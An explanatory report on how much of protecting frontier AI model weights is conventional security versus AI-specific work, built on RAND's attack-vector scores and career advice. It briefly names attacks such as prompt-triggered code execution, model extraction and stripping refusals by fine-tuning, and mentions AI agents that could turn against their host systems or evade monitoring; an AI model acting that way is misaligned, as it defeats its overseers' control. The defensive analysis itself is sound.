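# How much of protecting frontier AI model weights is conventional security, and how much is specific to AI

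## What has to be protected, and from whom

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, uses its weights to compute a reply to text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training is very expensive, but the finished weights are computer files that cost little to store, and anyone who has the files and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. Protecting the weights means keeping other people from stealing or copying the files, or from imitating the model closely enough that they don't need the files.

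Career advisers in AI safety often describe protecting model weights as mostly familiar security work. They say a thief would use phishing emails, bribed employees, compromised suppliers and break-ins, which any experienced security professional has dealt with. If they are right, AI developers can hire most of the people they need from banks and software companies, rather than from the much smaller pool of security professionals who also understand how models work. Much of the evidence comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the nonprofit research organisation RAND.

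### Why a stolen copy is worth so much

A finished set of weights is the product of everything that went into making the model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, a rumoured ten terabytes or more of training data for GPT-4, and all the developers' improvements in method. A thief gets the benefit of all this and has to pay only to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, the $78 million spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but that is harder to keep secret than the weights and may be possible to infer from them.

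These figures are from 2024, and newer models have long since overtaken the ones they cover. They also leave out salaries and infrastructure, as the study's lead author, Sella Nevo, pointed out in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*).

Theft of the weights creates a risk of misuse as well as a financial loss. A developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and monitors what customers ask it, and Nevo argued that neither safeguard survives a theft. The monitoring runs on the developer's servers, which the thief has no reason to use. The refusals are trained into the weights, and the thief can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples he chooses. The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy.

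Nevo said that whether a stolen model loses its value when better ones appear depends on the threat. In a race between countries, the model becomes less valuable, though it might still put the country that stole it years ahead of where it would have been. If the worry is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, such as building a biological weapon, the developer having a better model a few months later doesn't reduce that risk.

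In a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) compare weights with the other thing worth stealing, the know-how for building models. They note that a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas a weight file gives its holder a working capability at once. Know-how can also leak in a conversation at a party, but a model has far too many weights to leak that way.

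The size of a leading model's weights is uncertain. In 2024, RAND assumed that they take up terabytes, based on an outside estimate for GPT-4 from a 2023 podcast, and expected models to grow. Developers of the leading closed models generally keep their sizes secret, so it is hard to estimate them more precisely than to an order of magnitude. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, and storing them at lower precision can cut that by half or more. This size helps the defender. An engineer can memorize an architecture, but terabytes have to leave over a network or on a physical device, and the defender can watch for both.

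### Where the weights are exposed

RAND names five settings in which weights need protection:

- training, while the numbers are still changing;
- research on large trained models, for example fine-tuning them;
- internal use, where the developer's own staff put the model to work;
- the public API, the online interface through which customers send requests, sometimes see how likely the model thought each token, and sometimes fine-tune a version of their own;
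- a customer's premises, where another organisation runs the model itself.

The same weights may be in several of these settings at once, and a safeguard that works in one can be useless in another. For example, the developer does not control the building when the weights are on a customer's premises.

A developer can keep unused weights on a disconnected disk, but a model served through a public API must have its weights loaded in the memory of machines that take requests from strangers and send answers back. Even RAND's strictest level of protection, which calls for storage on a completely isolated network, makes an exception for weights in production use. RAND wrote in 2024 that serving customers at that level would need further research and development.

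Model weights can be isolated more tightly for customers who accept the restrictions this brings. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design with strict internal partitions and data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. RAND thinks builders could start on it with proven technology, but the limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access rule it out for most purposes. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, which leaves out ordinary paying customers.

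### How RAND studied the problem

The 2024 study has six authors. Nevo, Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott, Yogev Bar-On and Henry Bradley worked at RAND, and Dan Lahav was from the company Pattern Labs. They spent more than a year on it and drew on several hundred written sources, but they relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts, according to the methodology chapter (the conclusion says 31). Eighteen of the 32 were current or former staff of frontier AI companies: eight senior security staff, six other senior staff, and four former employees who were now independent AI experts. The other 14 were six government specialists in information security, six people from the security industry, and two specialists in insider threats.

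The resulting list has 38 attack vectors, which are distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. An attack was included if there was evidence that someone had carried it out against a real system, if several experts vouched for cases that were not public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. Several of the attacks specific to AI systems were included on the last of these grounds.

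The experts then helped to score each attack from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. Each score represents roughly how likely a single operation would be to succeed with that attack against an average technology company with only basic protection. The authors looked for the centre of the experts' opinions rather than computing a strict average. They threw out claims that known cases contradicted and held workshops where the experts could argue with one another. Finally, they assigned each defence to the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on the attack it protects against, and adjusted the results through further rounds of consultation.

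All of this is informed judgement, and some of it is better informed than the rest. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. They largely agreed about ordinary digital intrusion and weaker attackers, but disagreed far more about what states can do. Most said they were very unsure about the attacks specific to AI. This limits how well the study can show how much of the work is conventional, because judgements about conventional attacks draw on decades of incidents, while those about AI-specific attacks drew, in 2024, on a young research literature and some guesswork.

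The scope is also narrow. RAND considered only theft, copying and mimicry of weights, and only the measures AI companies can take themselves. It excluded tampering with a model, misuse through its normal interface, the secrecy of training data and source code, and models whose weights the developer has published. That is why the list omits poisoned training data, a standard topic in AI security. Many of the subjects that distinguish AI security from other security are out of scope, so a finding that weight protection is mostly conventional would not necessarily apply to AI security in general.

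### Five classes of attacker, five levels of protection

Whether weights are secure depends on who is attacking them. RAND therefore defines five classes of attacker by operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint both sets of definitions unchanged. In the table, the sums and headcounts come from RAND. The examples come from RAND or Nevo, except for the last, which applies RAND's definition to weights.

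| Attacker class | Size of the operation | Example attacker | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some security skill, several days, up to $1,000 | A teenager running attack scripts from the internet | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000, own tools | A professional hacker working alone | SL2 |
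| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and skill but real access | A ransomware gang, or a researcher at the company who decides to take the model | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | A Russian or Chinese state group after commercial secrets | SL4 |
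| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | About 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | A leading intelligence service that has made one company's weights a national priority | SL5 |

RAND puts a ransomware gang and a disgruntled employee in one class because stopping either costs about the same and many of the defences overlap. The employee is already past the first line of defence, and the gang may get past it with a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know of or has not fixed. OC4 and OC5 operations differ in priority as much as in skill. A top cyber power can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Nevo compared the two to a country's regular army and its special forces.

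The levels are cumulative. SL1 means using modern products and cloud platforms sensibly. SL2 is industry best practice with no gaps, though it does not try to stop insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks remaining at that level. SL3 limits who can reach the weights and how, and adds a second independent layer of security so that one failure does not expose everything. SL4 requires four such layers and moves the most important safeguards from software into hardware. SL5 requires eight layers. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but says only that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach and thought achieving it would probably require help from the national security community.

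None of this determines which level a developer's model needs. RAND meant the levels as a common measure, partly for the voluntary policies in which AI companies base their precautions on what a model can do. Such policies have since become common. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

The scale is also more reliable for the least capable attackers than for the most capable. Nevo said that security teams see tens of thousands of OC1 and OC2 attacks a year and know well what stops them, but that there is "huge uncertainty" about the top classes. Some of RAND's experts thought that SL3 would hold off any attacker, while others thought that nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo had heard experts claim that standard industry practice is enough against the most capable states, which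 he thought past cases had clearly disproved. He also thought that the pessimists somewhat overstated their case, since states are known to have sought some secrets and failed to get them.

### What "specific to AI" can mean

"Specific to AI" has at least three meanings, so people who argue about how much of this work fits that description may be arguing about different things.

"Specific to AI" can mean that an attack exists only against AI systems. Model extraction and distillation are clear examples, because both rely on a model's answers. Extraction uses those answers to work out some or all of the model's actual weights, and distillation uses them to train another model to behave in a similar way.

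"Specific to AI" can mean that the defence requires knowledge of how models work, whatever the attack looks like. A researcher who copies the weights onto a private drive is committing insider theft, which banks also face. To prevent it, the developer needs software that lets researchers test and fine-tune the model without being able to copy the file. An engineer who doesn't know what researchers do with weights will build a tool that either lets the weights leak or stops the researchers from working.

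"Specific to AI" can also mean that an outsider could not learn the job quickly. A job can be AI-specific in this sense but not in the other two, or the reverse. RAND lists flaws in the ML stack, the software and hardware that train and run models, under AI-specific attacks. But a flaw in a graphics-processor driver may be an ordinary programming error, and a good engineer from elsewhere could learn to find and patch it without much trouble. Shielding a server room so that nobody can read its faint radio emissions has nothing to do with AI, but very few people could learn to do it in a month.

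How much of the work is specific to AI depends on what we count. The share is small if we count only attacks that work only against AI systems. It is larger if we count defences that require knowledge of models, because ordinary attacks sometimes call for such defences. Counting whatever is slow to learn includes spycraft that predates AI by decades and may leave out AI work that a newcomer could master in a few months.

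RAND does not sort the work by who could do it. For a question about hiring that is the useful way to cut it, and the sorting adopted here, which is not RAND's, has three parts:

- *Conventional security* is work that an experienced security professional from another industry already knows how to do.
- *State-grade security* is work against intelligence services. The methods are old, but few people outside defence, intelligence and the largest technology firms have practised them.
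- *AI-specific work* is work that nobody can do well without knowing how models are trained, run or queried.

Here, "AI-specific" describes the defences, because an employer has to ask what the person in the job must know. Conventional and AI-specific work can overlap. For instance, keeping an intelligence service away from weights while a model is running may take both experience of countering spies and knowledge of models.

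This report treats state-grade work as a separate category because either side of the argument could otherwise claim it. None of it depends on AI, so it could be counted as conventional. But RAND found that even some senior security experts don't know about certain tools that well-funded states use, or assume those tools can't work. A company that hired only from the ordinary security market could fill every post and still have nobody who had faced an OC4 attacker.

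## Three views of how much is conventional

People who write about protecting weights hold three views on how much of the work is conventional. The *conventional view* is that most of it is. The *AI-specific view* is that standard practice covers a lot of the work but leaves a gap where it matters most, and that closing the gap takes people who understand models. The *state-grade view* is that the hard part is defending against intelligence services.

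Few authors hold only one of these views. RAND's 2024 study, for example, has passages that support each of them.

### The conventional view

RAND lists 38 attacks and says most security experts will find a majority of them familiar. It calls these "mundane" and explains them for readers new to security. RAND's experts disagreed about a great deal, but many independently stressed the importance of modern, well-built security foundations. These are the systems that let a security team see and control what happens on its network, and they make other safeguards more effective. Many experts also thought plenty of organisations outside frontier AI already had many of the recommended measures in place, especially at the lower levels.

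The best argument for this view is that a thief needs only one way in and will usually take the easiest. Jeffrey Ladish used to work on security at Anthropic and now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could misuse AI. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he gave the example of Lapsus$, a hacking gang he described as not far from a group of teenagers. In 2022 the gang broke into Nvidia, whose chips AI developers depend on, and stole source code and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees. Its members tricked people to get in and then moved through the network, all without using a zero-day. They also stole source code from Microsoft. If companies like these can lose secrets to such simple methods, an AI developer with gaps in its ordinary defences could lose its weights the same way.

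Consistent with this argument, RAND generally recommends that a developer put mature versions of one level's measures in place before spending on the next, unless the developer has to move up several levels within a few years.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, made a similar point about training in an interview reprinted in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025). He called security "a relatively mature field" that people can learn elsewhere and then apply to AI. Much of the work he had in mind was "blocking and tackling", meaning the basics. He said companies already know they need to do these things, but doing them takes a lot of work and many attempts.

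So conventional work can still be hard, and familiar attacks can still succeed. Companies keep falling for phishing, though every security professional knows about it. RAND's remark also covers only attacks, and some familiar attacks call for AI-specific defences.

### How the career advice changed

The conventional view has shaped the career advice that AI safety organisations give, though that advice has changed a good deal since 2019.

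In February 2018 Open Philanthropy started looking for a full-time security expert to help the organisations it funded, some of which worked on AI and some on pandemics. Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019), who worked there, reported that it still hadn't found one. Good security people had many other job options, often running large teams for six- or seven-figure pay. Open Philanthropy's needs also didn't match any standard job title, and its staff knew too little about security to judge candidates well.

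Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested that people who already cared about global catastrophes should consider learning security. Their best guess was that these people should train on a top industry team, such as Google's, or perhaps at an intelligence agency, such as America's NSA or Britain's GCHQ. They added that the people they had consulted disagreed about this and that they themselves hadn't looked far into the details.

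Sending someone to Google to prepare for work at an AI developer makes sense only if most of the skill carries over. But Zabel and Muehlhauser also expected states to attack leading AI projects, and they thought recruits who cared about catastrophes might focus more than others on resisting states, so their advice included the state-grade view from the start. They estimated current demand at roughly 3 to 15 people, thought it more likely than not that demand would pass 25 within ten years, and considered a figure above 75 at least plausible.

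The field was still tiny in 2022. Ladish and Heim (2022) followed up the 2019 post with *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, which argued that advanced attackers were likely to target AI developers and their suppliers. Ladish recalled in his talk that he and one colleague, both part-time, were Anthropic's entire security team at the time. By February 2024 the team had a few dozen people under Jason Clinton, who had come from Google, and the company planned to double it. If Anthropic's staff are the kind of specialist Zabel and Muehlhauser meant, one company had already reached the number they thought likely for the whole field by 2029.

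Jarrah Bloomfield's career review for 80,000 Hours gives the most general advice. It opens with the phishing email that gave Russian hackers the messages of John Podesta, the chair of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. Bloomfield recommends defensive jobs that teach a broad range of skills, such as securing laptops, cloud systems, applications and staff accounts, and says people can start in IT support. He also suggests taking at least one machine learning course, because AI might change security everywhere.

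In April 2023, 80,000 Hours made information security one of its top career recommendations, in *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths*. One reason was that people at AI labs often said these roles were important and hard to fill. Another was that someone who trained and never found a job at an important organisation would still have skills that other employers wanted. The second reason depends on those skills being mostly conventional.

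Some readers doubted whether AI safety needed its own security people. Under Bloomfield's review on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where much of this advice appeared, one reader asked why organisations couldn't simply hire ordinary professionals and explain what they needed. Someone replied that they had asked the head of security at a large technology company what might happen if a powerful model leaked, and that one of his recommendations was for AI labs to buy cyber insurance. The person replying thought the security head was used to worrying about whether a company survives, and added that many companies and security professionals deliberately don't try to defend against states. This is one anecdote, but it shows how someone very good at conventional security could still leave out the attackers that most worry AI safety organisations.

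Later advice was more specific about who should apply. Chaver wrote *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). After an investigation Chaver called relatively shallow, Chaver concluded that the field most lacked mid-career security engineers from frontier AI developers, the largest cloud companies or national security, and engineers who had worked in depth on the systems and hardware that run models. Chaver estimated that about 120 people had done significant work on the list's top five problems, which included protecting weights, and that their effort amounted to perhaps 40 to 60 full-time jobs. Chaver still considered it an advantage for security that many of the techniques already exist.

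The career guide from 80,000 Hours had a new title, *AI security*, by 2026. The current version recommends the path to people who have security experience or can build it quickly. It says the work "still resembles conventional infosec", because the methods and mindset are similar, and that most roles require little or no knowledge of AI at the start. But its list of especially valuable skills starts with national security, followed by hardware security and cryptography. It says people who combine deep security experience with a real understanding of modern machine learning are among those in shortest supply.

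Throughout these years the advisers continued to believe that security skills transfer to AI. They first advised people with a technical background to learn security, but later sought people who already had years of security experience, preferably at a very large technology company or in national security.

All this advice comes from a small, connected group of people. Zabel, Muehlhauser, Karnofsky and Chaver have all worked for the same funder. Ladish gave feedback on the 2019 post and contributed to Bloomfield's review, and 80,000 Hours thanks both Bloomfield and Chaver for help with the 2026 version. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. The 2026 review also covers more than weights, including how to contain misaligned AI and how to check that countries comply with AI treaties, so its remarks about the whole field may apply less exactly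 to weight protection.

### The AI-specific view

80,000 Hours says the work resembles conventional security, but adds that AI security "requires novel approaches and techniques" because AI is advancing so fast and has properties that other technologies lack. It mentions two ways thieves might steal weights: an employee copying files to a personal account, which could happen anywhere, and side-channel attacks on graphics processors. These attacks work out secret data from the physical traces of a computation, such as how long it takes or how much power it uses.

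The fullest statement of this position is *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a research agenda that draws on structured interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. The participants ranked areas of work by importance and cost-effectiveness. The agenda describes frontier AI as both a valuable target and a source of new threats that "legacy cybersecurity practices alone cannot fully address".

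Two arguments support that claim for weights. Ordinary encryption protects a file while it is stored or moving across a network, but a model has to use its weights to answer. Participants ranked confidential computing, which shields data while a machine processes it, fourth in importance and tamper-resistant hardware built to hold weights eighth.

The other argument is about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Gekker and colleagues warn that traditional safeguards may no longer be enough when an agent can turn against the systems it runs on. Rules for what agents may do ranked third in importance, and a framework for managing the risks they pose ranked tenth. Formal verification ranked ninth. It means proving mathematically that a system cannot do a particular thing, such as move data out without permission.

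The rest of the top ten is more mixed. Participants ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage first and better sharing of incident reports second. The list also includes partnerships between government and AI companies and methods for auditing security, and other industries already have versions of both. Only one item, research into getting AI to write more secure code, isn't directly connected to guarding AI systems or defending them from states.

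The ranking by cost-effectiveness looks more conventional. The top three were a hub for tools and guidance, specifications for testing defences with simulated attacks, and plans for responding to incidents. All three would need adapting to AI, but a security professional from another industry would recognise them. Participants seem to have thought familiar kinds of work would give the best return for the money, even though several of the most important gaps were specific to AI.

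An agenda like this also makes new problems look like a bigger part of the job than they are. Experts asked where the field most needs progress are unlikely to mention keeping laptops updated, even if that takes up far more of a security team's week than the problems they do name. The agenda is good evidence that the participants thought important protections were missing, but not of how most security staff at an AI company should spend their time. It also covers all of AI security, not just weights.

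Some of the people behind the agenda also have a financial interest in it. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells security testing and auditing to AI developers and governments. Everett Smith co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring agents. The paper discloses that its recommendations could expand the market for both companies. RAND gave its independent reviewers this disclosure and asked them to check whether the methods or the recommendations favoured those interests.

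Lahav and Sella Nevo helped to write both the agenda and RAND's 2024 study, so the agenda isn't a rebuttal of the study. The study already contained much of the AI-specific view. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, though it wasn't yet ready for production. RAND also expected its advice on AI-specific protections to change rapidly, because nobody knew how well many of them worked.

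### The state-grade view

This view rests largely on RAND's judgement that SL5 was out of reach in 2024. RAND did not think anyone could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard industry principles. Developers would have to create some of the protections SL5 calls for, although RAND excluded from SL5 any that needed novel research or might prove unworkable.

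Many of these measures would be more familiar at an intelligence agency than at a software company. The developer would have to protect the weights as strictly as the US government protects its most sensitive intelligence. Somebody would supervise everyone who went near the machines. Executives and staff who handled sensitive material would get personal protection, and the developer would make its own hardware and software or buy them from an extremely reliable source. This helps explain why RAND expected developers to need government help.

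Part of the argument is that state attackers have large resources. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and RAND cites an estimate of $400 million to $800 million for North Korea. In 2023 the director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. States can also reuse what they build. If breaking into a company's systems takes a browser flaw worth $500,000, a state that already has the flaw pays very little to use it again, so the price does little to deter it.

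Ladish's main example was the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter. He said the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property alone and had every reason to protect it. But many companies worked on the project, and Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure ones and used that access to reach others. He said China then used much of what it had stolen to build a similar-looking fighter.

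The F-35's designs were spread among many contractors, while an AI developer can keep its weights in a few places. But the developer still depends on outside suppliers for chips, data centres and software, and a state that can't breach the developer directly can try each of them. The F-35 case shows that large budgets and strong motives don't guarantee protection against a patient state. It is weaker evidence of how hard it would be to steal one file from one well-guarded company.

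Ladish's informed guess in February 2024 was that most AI labs were between SL2 and SL3. He thought commercial incentives might get companies to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but were very unlikely to get them to SL5. He guessed that reaching SL5 might cost about a third of an AI company's budget, and he understood RAND to be suggesting that some of the research could take as long as five years. A company that paid for this would fall behind competitors that didn't.

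He therefore wanted heavy government involvement. The best attackers work for governments, and a company can't know whether it would withstand them until equally skilled people have tried to break in. Governments can also screen staff more thoroughly than employers can, and post armed guards. But he didn't want to leave the job entirely to governments. The NSA and the FBI have been hacked too, and Chinese state hackers once stole 22 million US government personnel records. In his view, most of the best defenders work at technology companies, and AI companies understand AI systems best.

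Gekker and colleagues also support the state-grade view. They write that AI developers face state threats too great for any company to deal with alone, and their participants ranked the deterrence strategy as the most important item. No company's security team can deter China, so if deterrence is the top priority, AI developers can't hire anyone to do some of the most important work on protecting weights.

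Karnofsky was less convinced that companies need the state. His interviewer suggested that model training might have to move inside the NSA. Karnofsky replied that if the NSA can be secure, a company probably can be too, with a lot of effort, by working out what the agency does differently and copying it. He also thought imperfect security was worth having. If a state needs many extra months to steal a model, or runs a real risk of being caught, the developer may have a better model by the time the theft succeeds. On this account, state-grade work is a set of practices that companies can learn, which brings it closer to conventional security. But many of those practices are secret, so a company would probably have to learn them from people who had used them in government.

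### Holding more than one view

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because authors have different attackers in mind. RAND's experts disagreed most about the highest security levels, and nearly everything they agreed on at SL1 and SL2 is conventional security.

RAND's position changes as the attacker gets stronger. At SL3 it already calls for a security team with some experience of state-backed hacking groups, and for software that lets staff use the weights but not copy them. At SL4 the team also needs experience of dealing with intelligence agencies and the ability to find zero-days itself. By SL5 the developer probably needs the government's help, as well as hardware designed for machine learning. So RAND is close to the conventional view for ordinary criminals, and combines the other two views for the most capable states.

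Ladish also holds all three views. He said that securing weights requires no new fundamental science and that companies can rely heavily on existing expertise. He also expected to need some new research, including work on special security chips, and thought companies could not reach SL5 without government. Karnofsky called the field mature, asked for research into new methods, and said it was "very, very hard" to stop a state from stealing a model.

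Even two people who both want to stop a top intelligence service may disagree about whether a developer most needs a former counter-intelligence officer or a chip designer who understands how models run.

### Where the views part

Six questions separate the views.

- What should we count? A count of attack types favours the conventional view, but a few unusual attacks may matter more than all the rest if they are the hardest to stop.
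- Which attacker should a developer plan for? A company worried about ransomware gangs can get most of what it needs from the ordinary job market. A company that expects to be a top target for Chinese intelligence can't.
- Can standard tools guard weights while a model is running? If chip makers and cloud companies can sell protection that works for any kind of data, developers can buy it and hire conventional staff to manage it. If the protection has to be designed around how models run, the AI-specific view is right about one of the most exposed parts of the system.
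- Is it theft to copy a model by asking it questions? Someone who trains a rival model on the answers may be a paying customer who never breaks into anything, so passwords and locked doors won't help. But if we count only the loss of the actual weights, much of this problem drops out.
- How much do AI agents change? A developer might treat an agent like an employee with limited permissions and extend the safeguards it already has. That may fail if agents work too fast for people to follow, or can get around monitoring designed for humans. Attackers can use AI as well, which might give a small gang abilities that only a state had before.
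- Which skill takes longer to learn? 80,000 Hours thinks that most people can pick up what they need to know about AI faster than they can become good at security. Experience against intelligence services may take longer to get than either, since so few employers can provide it.

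## Counting the attacks and the defences

The simplest evidence for the conventional view is RAND's list of 38 attack vectors, most of which thieves could use against any company. RAND divides them into nine categories. The last column of the table counts the vectors that only state attackers (OC4 and OC5) have much chance of using successfully, according to scores from RAND's experts.

| Category | What it covers | Vectors | Open only to states |
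|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Making a machine obey the attacker, usually through a software flaw | 4 | 0 |
| Compromising existing credentials | Phishing, cracked or leaked passwords, and widening the access they give | 4 | 0 |
| Undermining the access control system | Breaking the encryption or software that decides who gets in | 4 | 1 |
| Bypassing the security system | Configuration mistakes, forgotten copies, neglected ways of logging in | 3 | 0 |
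| AI-specific attacks | Flaws in the ML stack, tampering with its supply chain, tricking a model into running code, extraction, distillation | 5 | 1 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Reaching isolated networks, side-channel attacks, wiretaps | 3 | 1 |
| Unauthorised physical access | Anything from a planted USB stick to an armed raid | 7 | 4 |
| Supply chain attacks | Compromised equipment, code and vendors | 3 | 0 |
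| Human intelligence | Bribes, extortion, planted employees | 5 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **38** | **9** |

### How many of the attacks are specific to AI

RAND labels five of the 38 vectors (13%) AI-specific, but it describes two of the five as versions of other attacks on the list. Exploiting flaws in the ML stack is a subset of running unauthorised code, and tampering with the ML supply chain is a variation on ordinary supply chain attacks. In both cases, it says, the attacker may need more knowledge of machine learning but less skill than usual at finding flaws, because ML software was so insecure in 2024.

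In a third vector, prompt-triggered code execution, the attacker writes a prompt that gets a model to run their code. RAND notes that this overlaps with ordinary code execution. Dropping all three leaves model extraction and distillation, which are two of the 38 vectors, or 5%.

Dropping the third vector is debatable. The attack needs a model to read the prompt, so it exists only against AI systems, even if the steps that follow are familiar. Keeping it gives three vectors, or 8%.

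The count could also be higher, because some vectors in the other categories have an AI-specific side. RAND thinks graphics processors and other AI chips are more vulnerable to side-channel attacks than older hardware because they are newer. Its entry on forgotten copies of sensitive data includes training checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save during training. A security professional who doesn't know that training leaves these files behind might never look for them. Adding these two vectors to the original five makes seven, or 18%.

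So the share ranges from 5% to 18%, depending on what we count as specific to AI.

### Who can carry out the attacks

A score of 1 on RAND's scale means that a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. The operation succeeds if it helps the attacker get to the weights, even if he needs other attacks to finish the job. RAND treats a vector as feasible for a class of attacker if it scores above 1, which gives these totals:

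| Attacker class | Feasible vectors | Labelled AI-specific | Extraction or distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| OC2 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| OC3 | 29 | 4 | 1 |
| OC4 | 37 | 5 | 2 |
| OC5 | 38 | 5 | 2 |

The AI-specific share is between 10% and 20% for every class, but extraction and distillation are not feasible for amateurs or lone professionals. Distillation becomes feasible at OC3 and extraction at OC4, and even the most capable states score only 3 on each. The same states score 5 on 20 of the 38 vectors, including bribery, extortion and social engineering.

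Criminal gangs and insiders (OC3) score 4 or 5 on 13 vectors. Ten are ordinary attacks, such as exploiting unpatched software. The other three are the AI-specific attacks that resemble ordinary ones, so the AI-specific attacks these attackers were most likely to manage in 2024 were also the easiest for conventional security staff to recognise.

RAND says in its text that eight vectors are infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Its scores actually show nine. Eight of them become feasible at OC4:

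- deliberately building a flaw, or backdoor, into an access control product or algorithm;
- model extraction;
- side-channel attacks;
- getting past the controls on who can enter a building or room;
- defeating the physical protection built into hardware;
- an armed break-in;
- getting an agent hired by the developer;
- using leverage over the developer as an organisation.

The ninth, a military takeover, is feasible only for OC5. Extraction is the only one of the nine that RAND labels AI-specific. Many of the others are traditional espionage. For example, the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG and weakened the encryption in its devices.

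We can use these scores to divide the list roughly by the kind of work involved. Five vectors (13%) are labelled AI-specific. Another eight (21%) have nothing to do with AI and are attacks that only states could carry out. The remaining 25 (66%) are ordinary attacks that a criminal or an insider could carry out.

Conventional security probably makes up less than two-thirds of the work, because an attack that criminals can carry out can be much more dangerous when a state uses it. A gang scores 2 for direct access to large numbers of zero-days, while OC4 scores 4 and OC5 scores 5. A team that can handle a gang's zero-day attacks may be unable to handle a state's.

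An attack that scores 1 can still succeed. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the attack scores 1, but ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. RAND warns that the overall risk rises with the number of attempts, which its scores leave out.

### How uncertain the AI-specific scores are

RAND marks seven attack vectors as likely to change very rapidly: the five AI-specific ones, social engineering and password cracking. RAND thinks its experts' shared uncertainty about the AI-specific attacks should be a major concern for anyone seeking assurance that weights are secure.

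Some experts thought extraction was very easy, and others thought it was obviously infeasible. RAND settled on a score of 1 for criminal gangs, which does not reflect this disagreement. If the experts who called it very easy were right, extraction should not be on the list of attacks open only to states.

RAND found few real cases of AI-specific attacks, but it argued that AI infrastructure was probably more vulnerable than other infrastructure because the field was so young. It also expected new kinds of attack to appear, so the count of five includes only the attacks people had thought of by 2024.

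It also assumed that there were other attacks its experts didn't know about, particularly ones used by states. We can't tell whether a complete list would have a larger share of AI-specific attacks or of state-grade ones.

### Counting the defences

A developer hires people to build and run defences, so counting defences should be a better guide to hiring than counting attacks. RAND lists its recommended measures in five tables, one for each security level, but doesn't add them up. A simple rule is to count every bullet point in these tables as one measure, leaving out sub-points and the lines that carry over everything from lower levels.

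On a narrow count, only the measures RAND lists under "AI Model Resilience" are AI-specific. They include adding secret text in front of each user's prompt (SL2), limiting how many requests someone can make with the same credentials (SL3), and making every answer take the same time (SL5). A wider count adds measures on permitted interfaces, which let staff use the weights without copying them, and hardware limits on how fast data can leave.

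| Level | New measures | AI-specific, narrow count | AI-specific, wider count |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| SL2 | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| SL3 | 40 | 2 | 5 |
| SL4 | 41 | 2 | 4 |
| SL5 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **164** | **7 (4%)** | **13 (8%)** |

The wider count is closer to what an employer needs to know, because designing a good interface to the weights requires understanding how researchers use them. Adding confidential computing, the blocking of malicious queries, and research into ways of attacking the interfaces would bring the total to 16, which is still just under 10%.

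These numbers support the conventional view, but they count measures without accounting for how much work each one takes. Automatic screen locks at SL1 and keeping the weights on a completely isolated network at SL5 each count as one measure. SL5 adds the fewest measures of any level, yet it was the level RAND considered out of reach.

The list also counts some work more than once. For example, SL1, SL2 and SL3 each have an entry for keeping software up to date, with more frequent updates at each level. Each stricter version of the same measure adds to the conventional total, even though the same people would probably do the work.

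RAND also left out AI-specific defences with little evidence behind them, such as pruning (removing parts of a model), though it said some of these might prove useful. The AI-specific count is therefore low partly because researchers had tested few such defences by 2024.

The AI-specific share is larger among the measures that RAND thought most urgent. It gave developers eight priorities, most of which it thought they could achieve within about a year:

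- write a security plan focused on theft of the weights;
- keep all copies on a few closely monitored systems;
- reduce the number of people with access;
- strengthen the interfaces through which people use the model;
- set up a programme to deal with insider threats;
- build several layers of defence;
- hire outside experts to simulate realistic attacks;
- adopt confidential computing.
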